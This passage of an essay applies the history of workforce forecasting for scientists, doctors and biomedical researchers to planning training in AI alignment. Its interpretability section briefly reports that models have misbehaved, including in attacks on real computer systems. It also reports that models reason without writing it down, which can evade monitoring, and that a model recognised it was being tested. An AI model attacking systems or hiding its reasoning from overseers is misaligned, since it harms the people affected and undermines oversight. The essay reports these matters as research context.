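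One of the system's larger errors came from the scare over the Y2K bug, a fault that might have made software fail when the year 2000 began. The forecasters did not foresee how many computer specialists worried Australian companies would hire. Employment in computer services jumped from 121,000 to 164,000 in a year. A sudden scare about AI systems could affect alignment hiring in the same way.

Two Australian critics, Richardson and Tan, thought these forecasts were suitable only for broad groups, for about five years ahead, and for the whole country. For anything more detailed, they preferred to ask employers, recruitment agencies and recent graduates, and to commission special studies of skills that take a long time to learn. Meagher and Pang replied that it makes no sense to reject one method as unreliable in favour of others whose reliability nobody has measured.

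They are right about that, and the point also applies to alignment programs that rely on conversations with employers. But a method whose accuracy hasn't been measured isn't necessarily less accurate. Programs could find out how accurate these conversations are by recording what employers say they will need and checking it later, which would take almost no effort.

### What employers and expert panels can foresee

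Employers ought to have an advantage over national forecasters because they know their own plans. Brach (1980), in *Engineering Employment by Manufacturing Firms*, used data from 1957 to 1976 to examine how well very large American companies in aerospace, electronics, chemicals and oil predicted the number of engineers they would employ. The companies' forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. They were also less accurate in industries that spent more on research relative to sales, and in those that depended on the government to pay for research or buy the product.

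Both conditions are common in alignment research. AI companies spend heavily on research, and many non-profits depend on a few donors whose plans they don't control. If the pattern carries over, an AI company's estimate of how many alignment researchers it will want in three years should be less reliable than an oil company's estimate for engineers.

Companies also failed to carry out their hiring plans. Among chemical and oil companies, those that wanted the largest percentage increases in engineers were less able to achieve them, while those with rising profits did better. A training program that relied on every company's hiring target would therefore tend to train too many people, and the most ambitious targets would cause the largest errors.

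*Firm's Forecasts of Engineering Employment*, a 1982 article on 54 firms in the same four industries, proposes a simple model managers might use to improve their predictions. Brach had suggested something similar, based on how the number of engineers at a company relates to its sales, research spending and starting salaries. If such a model improves on a company's own forecast, the company must have been overlooking information it already had. A fellowship could try this with the AI companies that hire its graduates by comparing their stated plans with their research budgets.

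Employers may also have reasons to exaggerate a shortage. Richardson has argued that they gain from doing so, because somebody else may then pay to train people and they can avoid raising wages. Expanding companies may also be more willing to answer a survey about hiring. Both problems would make the forecast too high.

The Delphi method combines the judgement of several experts. Each expert gives an estimate anonymously. An organiser summarises the answers and sends them back, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until opinions settle. Anonymity should stop people from deferring to whoever is most senior. In early experiments, this kind of feedback improved group estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse.

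*The Use of the Delphi Procedures in Manpower Forecasting* describes a trial of the Delphi procedure at a large national retailer in the United States. Researchers compared experts' estimates of the need for professional staff with those from regression models, which predict staffing from its past relationship with other quantities, and then compared both with what happened. They also studied which information the experts had used and built a model from it. One company is too small a test to rank the two methods, but the design is good and an alignment employer could copy it.

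The Delphi method seems most useful where there is too little history for a regression, as in most alignment specialties. Its weakness is that experts can agree and still be wrong. If everyone on the panel expects the same research agenda to dominate, anonymous feedback will only make them more confident.

### Singapore and Ireland

Supporters of planning often point to Singapore and Ireland. Both countries expanded technical training and attracted foreign electronics companies, which hired many of the trainees. The agencies that recruited foreign investors, Singapore's Economic Development Board and Ireland's Industrial Development Authority, also advised their governments on the skills those investors would want.

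The agencies knew much more than an ordinary forecaster because they were negotiating with the future employers. They could also help make their forecasts come true, since a supply of engineers was part of what they offered those employers. Suppose an agency predicts 2,000 electronics jobs, the state trains 2,000 people, and companies move in to hire them. The forecast has no error, but it might have been wrong by 2,000 if nobody had acted on it. We therefore can't tell from accuracy statistics whether an agency foresaw the jobs or persuaded companies to create them.

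Singapore probably did some of both, since its technical schools deliberately trained slightly ahead of demand. Showing how much the training mattered would require knowing how many companies would have come anyway for the tax breaks, the port and the low wages.

When Ireland expanded electronics training from the late 1970s, its planners estimated the needs of one industry that the state was courting. They did not have a national occupational forecast like the one the United States published, and Hughes wrote in 1993 that the country was still developing a projection system. The Irish case resembles the Brazilian steelworks, but demand was less certain because investors were still negotiating, whereas the steelworks was already under construction. Many Irish graduates emigrated during the weak economy of the 1980s, so the state took a risk by training people ahead of demand.

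Ireland also funded one-year conversion courses that gave science graduates a qualification in electronics. These could increase the supply of qualified people much faster than new degree courses. If the government had added 100 places to the yearly intake of each type of course in autumn 1979, the conversion courses would have produced 400 extra people by summer 1983, when the first 100 extra students would have finished a four-year degree. After that, each type would have added 100 people a year.

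Conversion courses therefore plausibly produced much of the early increase in engineers, but we can't confirm this from the total number of new engineers. That would require counting how many people came from each kind of course and how many of them then took electronics jobs.

The courses also reduced how far ahead anyone had to forecast, from at least four years to about one. But they relied on Ireland already having enough science graduates to retrain. Those graduates had begun their broad education years before anyone knew that electronics companies would want them.

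## Forecasts of how many scientists and doctors would be needed

A one-year conversion course can't turn a graduate into a research scientist or a surgeon, so Castro's case for forecasting should be strongest in these professions. The US Congress relied heavily on forecasts when deciding how to support medical education, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980). Several of the best-known American forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

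### The shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers

In 1984 the White House's science office asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to study the supply of scientists and engineers. According to *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), a government auditor's testimony to Congress, an NSF policy division published its results in April 1987 and predicted a "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010. The figure that became famous was 675,000.

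The analysts started from the falling number of college-age Americans. The Scientist's *Preparing Future Ph.D.'s For A Changing Job Market* describes their model as a pipeline in which each pipe feeds a smaller one, from school to a first degree to a doctorate. Under this model, a fall in the number of teenagers would lead to fewer scientists.

NSF used "shortfall" to mean the gap between a historical or expected number of degrees and the number it projected, not the number of unfilled jobs. Suppose universities usually award 200,000 science degrees a year and the number drops to 173,000. By NSF's definition, the shortfall over 26 years is about 700,000, even if employers want only 150,000 graduates a year.

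Most people took the figure to mean a shortage of workers. Mervis (1991) reported that it had strengthened fears about America's ability to compete, and that people were using it to argue for more federal spending on science. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists*, Atkinson cited a related NSF prediction that the country would be almost 400,000 scientists short in 2000, and called for 3,000 new doctoral fellowships.

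The shortage never came. West (1994) reports that experts told a congressional subcommittee the study was "seriously flawed" and that many fields had a surplus. At the April 1992 hearing, Wells testified that the study had received little or no formal review from outside NSF. NSF had named nine reviewers, but eight told the auditors they had given no formal comments, and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials said that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction".

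The study passed NSF's internal checks, but the agency's head of public affairs refused to issue it as an official NSF report, so it came out with a disclaimer. The division mailed it to more than 2,000 people and published the results eight more times, and the number became much more widely known than the disclaimer.

### The professors who were supposed to retire

In 1989 William Bowen and Julie Ann Sosa predicted that the United States would run short of university teachers in the 1990s. Universities had hired many professors in the late 1960s and early 1970s to teach the baby-boom generation, and forecasters expected those professors to retire around the same time.

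The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), the report of a workshop on forecasting methods, explains why NSF's models were wrong. A deep recession cut state and federal budgets for education and research. The Cold War ended, and defence employers needed fewer scientists. Congress also abolished mandatory retirement, which let older professors stay on. The models left out how wages, immigration and moves between fields could bring supply and demand back into balance. Bowen and Sosa were forecasting part of the same market, so these events made their prediction less accurate too.

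A delay in retirements can ruin a forecast for the people who rely on it. Suppose a university expects 20 professors to retire each year, but they all decide to stay three years longer. It has no vacancies for three years, and then 20 a year after that. A planner looking at a 25-year period might still call the forecast fairly good, but a student who finishes a doctorate in the first year without vacancies can't find a job.

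Many students who started doctorates in the late 1980s found a much worse job market than they had expected. By 1995 the economists William Massy and Charles Goldman were forecasting a considerable oversupply of PhDs in most science and engineering fields. Their model also left out wages, so it could have overstated the oversupply.

### Too many doctors, then too few

American policy on doctors had already changed direction once by the mid-1970s. After more than a decade of expanding medical schools and favouring foreign doctors' visa applications, Congress decided that the country had enough doctors, but in the wrong places and specialties. In 1976 the government set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to work out how many it would need. Jacoby (1981), in *Physician Manpower*, gives its results:

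| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors available | 535,750 | 642,950 |
| Doctors required | 466,000 | 498,250 |
| Surplus | 69,750 (15%) | 144,700 (29%) |

The supply of doctors was easier to estimate than the need for them, because most of the doctors who would be at work in 1990 were already practising or in training. The committee's staff also had data on how 160,000 doctors had moved through specialist training.

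To estimate requirements, GMENAC set up a panel of experts for each of 16 specialties. The panels used a version of the Delphi method to agree on four quantities, which the committee then combined with an estimate of how many visits a doctor can handle:

doctors required = people who need care × share who see this specialist × visits per person × share of visits that need a doctor ÷ visits per doctor

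Small errors multiply in a formula like this. If the panels had set each of their four estimates 7% higher, the surplus for 2000 would have disappeared. Medical practice varied far more than that. Jacoby compares hospital areas in three New England states and shows that the country would need about 18,000 surgical specialists at the lowest local rates of surgery and 38,000 at the highest. GMENAC's figure was about 30,000.

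GMENAC's requirement for 1990 was 19% lower than that of another federal model, which projected how much care people would use instead of how much they needed. That puts the other model's requirement at about 575,000 doctors, more than the supply GMENAC predicted. The models counted trainee doctors differently, so this doesn't prove that a shortage was coming, but the surplus clearly depended on how the forecaster defined "required". GMENAC also treated a specialty as close to balanced if supply was within 20% of requirements, and its overall surplus for 1990 fell within that range.

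Psychiatry shows the difference between the two meanings of "need". GMENAC estimated that the country would have only about 80% of the general psychiatrists it needed. But GMENAC didn't think all the psychiatrists it called for could find paid work, because patients gave psychiatric care a low priority and insurers paid too little for it. Alignment programs would face the same problem if they trained people for research that would reduce risk but that nobody funds.

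GMENAC recommended that medical schools sharply reduce their intake and that fewer foreign-trained doctors enter the country. Six years later, its report was still the standard reference for policymakers, according to the introduction to an essay by Tarlov, the committee's chairman. *GMENAC revisited* reports that many of the recommendations had taken effect at least partly, but many others had not.

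Forecasters continued to predict a large surplus of doctors into the 1990s. California Healthline's *Physician Surplus* reports that Richard Cooper, a specialist in the medical workforce, saw an abundance of doctors but nothing close to the surplus of 165,000 that experts had predicted for 2000. A surplus is hard to observe, though, because extra doctors may fill their time with treatment that patients don't need, as Jacoby warned they would.

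Some forecasters later predicted shortages by 2020. The Robert Graham Center's *Excess, Shortage, or Sufficient Physician Workforce* compares three models in which the number of family doctors grows by 3.2%, 2.1% or 0.8% a year from 2005 to 2020. Over those 15 years, the number would grow by 60%, 37% or 13%. In separate advice on family medicine, the center suggests avoiding claims of shortage or surplus based on even moderately distant forecasts.

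### Planning biomedical research since 1974

The closest precedent for planning alignment training is a US law on training medical researchers. In its budget for 1974, the Nixon administration proposed phasing out federal fellowships for health research. It argued that nobody had adequately shown a need for them, and that many of the people trained never went into research. Almost the entire biomedical research community objected. Congress kept the fellowships, but the National Research Act of 1974 allowed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to give the new National Research Service Awards only in subjects where "there is a need for personnel".

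The law also called for a continuing study of how many researchers the country needed, in which subjects, and with what training. These are nearly the same questions that a forecast for alignment research would have to answer. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Nation's Health Needs* (2005) is the twelfth assessment under the law, and it recounts the advice of the earlier ones. For doctoral training in the basic biomedical sciences, the main changes were:

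| Report | What the committee saw | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Research funding and university enrolments, studied for 90 days | Keep funded places at the present level |
| 1976 | More than enough new PhDs | Cut places by 10% |
| 1977 | More PhDs and more people in temporary research jobs | Cut by another 10% |
| 1978–81 | The same worries, but also a risk of damaging good programs | No further cuts |
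| 1985 | Biotechnology companies recruiting PhDs | Train more people |
| 1989 | Places down from about 4,000 in 1985 to under 3,700 in 1987 | Raise them to 5,200 by 1995 |
| 1994 | Slower hiring in biotechnology | Hold places at 5,175 |
| 2000 | A supply of PhDs far above forecast demand | Hold PhD production steady |
| 2005 | Supply and demand in reasonable balance | Keep at least the 2002 number of places |

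Under the law, the committees were supposed to forecast need, but their advice mostly followed the job market at the time. They recommended cuts when PhDs seemed plentiful and expansion when companies were hiring. By 1994 NIH had almost reached the target that the 1989 committee set, but biotechnology hiring already seemed to be slowing. A student who took one of the new places in 1990 and finished in six years would have entered the job market in 1996. This is the timing problem in the cobweb model, but here both the students and a national committee made the mistake.

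The committees could estimate the supply of researchers reasonably well, although they had poor data on how many medical doctors did research and how many foreign scientists would stay. The 2000 committee used a life-table model to estimate the size of the workforce each year up to 2005 from researchers' ages, new PhDs, retirements and deaths. Demand was much harder to estimate. The 1975 committee considered only demand for university teachers. Later committees added industry and hospitals, but by 1997 the committees had decided that the older models of supply and demand could not produce valid forecasts. The 2000 report also moved away from detailed recommendations on how many people to train.

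The 2005 committee warned against taking its model's results literally. Demand depended on the economy, government research budgets and how fast scientists made discoveries. The committee added that nobody in the 1970s could easily have used the workforce and number of degrees at the time to predict the growth of biomedical research in the 1980s and 1990s.

NIH didn't always follow the advice, and sometimes carried out only part of a plan. In 1976 the committee wanted to move most training in the behavioural sciences from doctoral students to people who already had doctorates, without changing total funding. NIH cut the doctoral places from 1,754 in 1975 to 653 in 1980 but added only 137 places for people with doctorates, so the total number of places fell by almost half.

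The awards were also too small a part of the system to control it, making up only 22% of NIH's spending on graduate education in these fields. Research grants paid for many other students, and Massy and Goldman thought universities admitted them largely to work as research and teaching assistants. In 1998 another National Research Council committee called for slower growth in the number of life-science students, but it left the decision mainly to professors, departments, universities and the students themselves, who would not have had to act on even a perfect forecast.

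### When research funding doubled

NIH's budget doubled from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003. The number of research grants rose by 37%, from 33,570 to 45,922, while total grant funding rose by 88%. The average grant grew from about $285,000 to $393,000, enough for each project to employ more students and junior researchers. After 2003, the budget went back to growing by less than 10% a year.

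In this kind of boom, laboratories train people faster than permanent jobs open up. A laboratory head who trains one new PhD every three years over a 30-year career will train ten. If the number of laboratories stays the same, only one of those ten can become a laboratory head. The other nine have to do something else, unless funding keeps growing fast enough to open new laboratories.

The National Academies report that more than 80% of new PhDs in the biological sciences took postdoctoral positions, which are temporary research jobs for people who have just finished a doctorate. They also report that these researchers were waiting longer for a regular job. Postdoctoral researchers are useful in a shortage because employers can hire them at once. But most of them cannot set their own research agendas, and by 1994 the National Research Council had noticed that scientists were winning their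 first major independent grant at older ages. The 2005 committee feared that slower budget growth would make it even harder for young scientists to become independent.

An oversupply of researchers may not cause much unemployment. A study of people who finished doctorates between 1981 and 1992 found that 87% of those with National Research Service Awards were in research-related jobs, but only about 37% held faculty positions seven or eight years after the doctorate. Some of the others had probably chosen industry over a university post. In alignment research, a surplus of junior people could lead them to take one fellowship after another, and a program that counted them all as "working in AI safety" would miss the surplus.

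The 2005 committee recommended that NIH increase training places in line with its spending on outside research. This rule is sensible if funding grows steadily, but it would have made the boom worse. If NIH had followed it starting in 1998, it would have nearly doubled its training places in five years, and many of the extra students would have finished after the growth stopped.

The committee's other recommendations relied less on prediction. It asked for a standing committee to monitor the workforce, and for NIH to track what happened to the people it trained. It also wanted training broad and deep enough for scientists to move between fields. After thirty years of trying to forecast needs, the committees relied partly on present demand and flexible skills.

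### Why demand was so hard to predict

The workshop behind the 2000 report brought together economists, federal officials and others who used these forecasts. It was a response to repeated failures to predict the market for doctoral scientists. People had been trying since the 1950s, and the National Research Council concluded that they had not produced accurate forecasts.

The economist George Johnson told the workshop that employment and wages in a profession depend on at least ten outside variables, of which two or three can be predicted well for twenty years or more. These mainly concern the age of the population. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1980 forecast of how many Americans would be 16 or older in 1995 was 6.3% too low, even though everyone in that group had already been born. Immigration is one likely reason.

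Demand for scientists depends heavily on what governments decide to fund. Vetter writes in *Supply and Demand for Scientists* that a correct forecast has to anticipate both the economy and the spending decisions of Congress and the administration. A forecaster can do this fairly well for a year or two, because officials have already committed much of the money and the students about to graduate are already enrolled. Forecasting ten years ahead is harder because officials have not yet made the spending decisions.

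People also move between fields, so counting degrees is a poor way to predict who will be available. Among Americans with a bachelor's degree in computer science, 53.5% took jobs outside the field, and only a third of people in computer science jobs had a degree in the subject. People with doctorates probably move less, and university departments rarely hire from other fields. But physicists who couldn't find work in physics have gone into finance.

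The workshop report recommends several inexpensive improvements. Forecasters should update their models regularly, which would have given earlier warning that the good job market predicted for the 1990s was not coming. They should also compare scientists' pay with that of people of similar ability in other professions, and publish scenarios instead of a single number for distant years. But the National Research Council warns that the actual number can fall outside the high and low scenarios, and that some readers will reduce any range to a single number.

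### When people act on a forecast

Defenders of these forecasts have a good argument that a forecast that turned out wrong may still have been useful, because it may have changed what people did. A forecast of shortage may persuade more students to enter a field, and a forecast of surplus may persuade schools to admit fewer. GMENAC explicitly made its prediction for 2000 conditional. According to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy*, the surplus would appear only without early and strong intervention.

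GMENAC's influence can explain only part of the missing surplus, because American medical schools never made the cuts needed to remove it. The schools were producing about 16,500 graduates a year. If they had cut their intake in 1981, the first smaller class would have graduated in 1985, and the 16 classes from 1985 to 2000 would have had to be about 55% smaller to remove the surplus by 2000. GMENAC also expected at least 2,500 Americans a year to return from foreign medical schools, starting in 1983. Even if the government had stopped all of them, the domestic classes would still have had to shrink by more than a third.

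The defence is even weaker for NSF's forecast. The forecast may have encouraged some students to start doctorates, which would have helped prevent a shortage. But the recession, cuts in military spending and the end of mandatory retirement all reduced demand, and the forecast caused none of them.

Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to judge by stating what they expect under different decisions. The National Academies explain that a conditional forecast answers a "what if" question, such as what would happen to the job market if NIH spent more on some areas of biology. An alignment funder could predict that 100 new posts and 150 new trainees would leave 50 people without a post. If programs respond by training only 110, the funder can rerun the forecast with the new number and check whether the rest of it was right. Without a record of the original assumptions, the funder could explain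 away almost any mistake by saying that people had acted on the forecast.

### Forecasters who gain from a shortage

NSF funds science education and research, so a predicted shortage of scientists gave Congress a reason to increase NSF's budget. In 1991 a congressional committee was investigating whether politics had influenced the prediction. The 2000 workshop committee recommended that NSF collect data and leave forecasting to outsiders, because even the appearance of a conflict of interest could damage trust in the agency's figures. It did not accuse NSF of inventing the shortage.

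Alignment research has few forecasters with no stake in the result. A fellowship that predicts a shortage of researchers is also making a case for its own funding, and AI companies may have the motives to exaggerate that Richardson described. Their predictions can still be right, and they often have the best information. It would help if they published their assumptions and had someone with no stake review them before the forecast was widely repeated.

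Forecasters don't always reach the conclusion that serves their interests, though. University laboratories depend on doctoral students, so professors have a reason to want more of them. AdjunctNation's *Can a Country Really Have Too Many Science Ph.D.s?* (2001) notes that the 11 members of the 2000 biomedical committee came largely from universities. They still reported that the country was producing too many PhDs.

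## How well the alignment field has foreseen its own needs

Alignment organisations have published almost nothing like the workforce forecasts that governments made for scientists and doctors. They have announced what kinds of people they wanted to hire, and a few groups have surveyed employers. Most of these announcements and surveys describe current needs or give no date, so they are hard to score as forecasts, but a few are precise enough to compare with what happened next.

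Research directions also end for reasons unrelated to skill forecasts. Suppose a team hires engineers to test a theory that turns out to be false. The team was right that it needed engineers for the test, and its forecast was mistaken only if it had also expected to need them for years afterwards.

### MIRI's mathematicians, engineers and policy staff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, so it has a longer record than almost any other alignment organisation. Around 2013 it was looking for great mathematicians, and its staff said they did not want great programmers yet. They thought most of the problems in making a powerful AI safe were still philosophical, and somebody had to restate them as mathematics before anyone could write useful code.

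MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* uses the study of cause and effect as a model. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether people can infer causes from observations alone. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that they sometimes can, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. In a study guide for newcomers, MIRI explained that its research was mainly mathematics, although many people expected software engineering or machine learning. The guide listed topics to study, so some readers probably trained in them because of it.

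Others had doubts at the time. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of a meeting between MIRI's leaders and three of their critics. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that using statistical methods similar to neural networks would necessarily make an AI dangerous.

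But MIRI had not misjudged how AI would develop. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, told the same meeting that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably some clumsy combination of machine learning and narrower programs. MIRI wanted mathematicians because it hoped for a different kind of AI, designed to be safe from the start, and thought they could work out the theory. Muehlhauser also had more practical reasons, such as academics' greater interest in technical research. MIRI's need for mathematicians therefore depended on whether anyone could build the safer kind of AI in time, which a forecast of skills could not determine.

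By late 2017 MIRI (2017) wanted to hire "exceptional software engineers" and try out some of its ideas in code. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained that the organization had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. Its new projects could use excellent engineers from many backgrounds to write software that would test the researchers' intuitions about new foundations for AI. Applicants did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

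This resembles the move from mathematics to engineering that MIRI had described, except that MIRI's engineers were supposed to help find the theory. In the example of cause and effect, engineers applied a theory that mathematicians had already worked out.

MIRI also helped people retrain. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists and gave some programmers grants to study machine learning for three months. The grants were meant to help people enter AI safety generally, and machine learning skills were useful to many other employers, so recipients did not depend on MIRI's plans.

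Hiring targets are among the few numerical forecasts in the alignment field that anyone can check. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to add about ten research staff over two years. It added eight, and a ninth was about to start, so the forecast was 25% too high, or about 11% if the ninth counts. In November 2018, one of MIRI's recruiters expected it to hire about ten engineers over the next year. About a year later, he said it had hired around five, so his forecast was about 100% too high.

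A more important forecast was about how long the work would last. In November 2018 MIRI wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Twenty-five months later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the research that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different experiments.

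Soares did not know whether his team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. None of these would show that engineers were the wrong people to hire. MIRI kept most of the research private, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers sped it up. The clear forecasting mistake was about how long the work would last. An engineer who checked MIRI's hiring targets in 2019 would have found the two-year target fairly accurate, but nothing in it indicated that the project would stop being a priority a year later.

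MIRI also still needed some mathematicians. The public work from 2020 that it found most interesting was two mathematical frameworks, one for describing agents and the other for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Someone who started a roughly six-year doctorate in 2013 would have finished while MIRI was recruiting engineers, but could still have found suitable problems there.

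MIRI (2024) then changed its priorities again, announcing that policy and communication would probably come before research. Its leaders had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and had found the public and politicians more receptive than they expected. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum in 2023 that opened with a question about how likely AI was to cause doomsday. He wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of that year. Although MIRI had worked on AI risk for about two decades, it had less than a year's notice of the interest that changed which staff it needed.

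One reader wondered whether people recruited for technical ability could make this change. In a footnote, a MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities and suggested that MIRI do more technical research to support regulation, for example on safety standards. Some of the researchers could have moved to that work without becoming lobbyists.

### Calls for social scientists, engineers and product builders

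In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that many alignment methods train an AI on human judgments, which depend on people's biases and on how the question is asked. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. Models then could not argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people debated in place of the AI systems. OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to work on this.

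The article argued that social scientists would help make AI safe, but it didn't predict that employers would hire many of them. GPT-3, a much more capable language model, appeared the following year, and as models improved, researchers could use them as debaters instead of people. This weakened one argument for the experiments, but the broader argument holds because the judges are still people. Large training programs for social scientists did not follow. Anthropic's fellowship for experts in subjects such as cognitive science comes fairly close, but its main purpose isn't to study how people judge AI systems.

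In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones (2021) wrote that a shortage of excellent engineers was limiting safety research at Anthropic, where he worked, and that several other organisations had told him the same. The need arose because GPT-3 gave researchers a real system on which to test ideas about what might go wrong, and the experiments required hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom software. Jones wrote that few people in AI safety had invested in engineering skills until 18 months earlier, "and it shows in our recruitment".

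By this account, the field had failed to foresee one of the largest changes in the skills it needed. Jones was describing jobs that were already open, not making a forecast, but his description has held up well. Between 2023 and 2026, more than a third of the AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board called for software engineering.

The missed forecast probably did less damage than it would have in a profession where training takes longer. Jones estimated that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time work. Great programming ability and experience with software that runs across many computers were harder to find. But other industries had been training people with these skills for years, so alignment employers could recruit them once they recognized the need. Every engineer at Anthropic in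 2021 had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety.

A year later, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended Jones's argument to web developers, designers, product managers and founders. Ought was a non-profit that built its own AI research assistant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Ought had each called for the kind of people they employed or planned to employ. Each knew its own needs best, but the titles presented those needs as the whole field's. Anyone choosing a career from the titles alone would have found three different recommendations in four years.

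Jones had at least checked with other employers. He mentioned social science only as one of about a dozen specialities that an engineer might usefully bring.

### The change in interpretability

Interpretability became a standard part of alignment training. For years the most ambitious researchers hoped to explain a neural network completely. They tried to break it into components people could understand and describe how those components together produced its behaviour.

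*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that this was no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team now prefers research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs people to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, and to explain the causes publicly.

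The old goal had also proved difficult. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them. The change was therefore a response partly to slow progress and partly to problems that had become urgent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change almost exactly a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they had moved from reverse-engineering networks to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and that they would measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said he had been influenced by Anthropic's research on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

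Anyone who followed both teams therefore had about a year's notice that Anthropic might change direction too. A year is long enough for a fellowship like MATS but much too short for a doctorate. Someone who began a doctorate in autumn 2021 on fully explaining neural networks, and took the median time, would finish in mid-2027, after both teams had changed direction.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many interpretability researchers the field would need, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. Fellowships mostly offered the topics their mentors were working on, so they were following present demand. But present demand also included skills outside those topics. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire, and a course in interpretability would not have prepared people for that role.

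People who trained for the old goal can still use much of what they learned. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an Anthropic fellowship project that came out in October, shortly before the team announced its new priorities. The project improved the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The original tool averages Jacobians from many positions in a text, but some of those positions contribute mostly noise.

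Kola Ayonrinde, who led the project, sorted the model's internal activity into clusters, calculated a separate Jacobian for each one, and gave them different weights. The weighting mostly meant discarding the clusters that gave poor results. The new version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The work took linear algebra, programming and familiarity with a network's internal activity, all of which a researcher would also have needed for the older work.

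The case suggests that a change in a team's research agenda is a poor measure of how much its skills have changed. But one project isn't enough evidence that most interpretability researchers will adapt so easily. Investigating an incident also takes skills that programming exercises are unlikely to teach, such as weighing rival explanations of what a model did and explaining it clearly to the public.

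### What employers told the surveys

Between 2017 and 2019, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of AI safety. In 2019 they asked the leaders which kinds of talent their own organisations and the movement as a whole would need more of over the next five years. Management and expertise in government and policy both ranked near the top.

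Those five years are over, and AI safety employers have since advertised many policy jobs. That fits the forecast but is weak evidence for its accuracy, because the forecast was a ranking and didn't include hiring numbers. Many of the respondents also worked on other causes, such as global poverty and animal welfare, so the forecast could have been right for the movement as a whole but wrong for alignment.

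More recent surveys have focused on AI safety. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd) introduces interviews that MATS conducted in early 2024, each lasting half an hour to two hours. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey by 80,000 Hours. MATS Research held another round of interviews at the end of 2025.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Most wanted or hardest to find |
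|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd | Winter and spring 2024 | 31 researchers, leaders, funders and others | Iterators, and Amplifiers at growing organisations |
| Barnes | 2025 | 38 people who run organisations | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI |
| MATS Research | Last quarter of 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Senior researchers who can supervise others |

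The two surveys from 2025 seem to give newcomers opposite advice, mostly because they refer to different jobs. Several people told Barnes that talent, or one to three years of building a relevant skill, could be enough to get hired after a short course or fellowship on AI, but this advice excluded technical AI research. MATS Research found that employers were extremely selective and wanted people who needed little supervision. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, employers also wanted people who could lead work independently, but they accepted a strong record from outside AI safety.

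The people MATS interviewed in 2024 did not agree about what the field would need in future, so MATS relied on what they wanted at the time. It decided to favour Iterators in its intake and to avoid selection methods that would turn away many Amplifiers. This is one of the clearest cases of a program using a survey to choose whom to train.

The decision held up for at least a year and a half. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators at the end of 2025, so a fellow who trained from summer to autumn 2024 would have prepared for a type still in demand. Assuming no change was a good forecast for a three-month program. It may not be a good forecast for that fellow's whole career, because most of the technical organisations in the later interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. They also expected to need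 fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

The shortage of supervisors was partly visible in 2024. MATS began that study to test a common claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck, and found it only partly true, mostly for medium-sized organisations. By late 2025 the shortage was one of the main obstacles to growth. Even organisations with enough money could not take on many beginners, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. Some large, established organisations had spare capacity but could not get approval for new posts.

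Meanwhile, programs continued to produce many junior researchers. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If half of them took junior jobs in the field and each supervisor could manage five, employers would need 200 to 250 supervisors for that year's group alone. The actual number could be quite different, because nobody has a reliable recent estimate of how many people already work in AI safety or how many of them can supervise.

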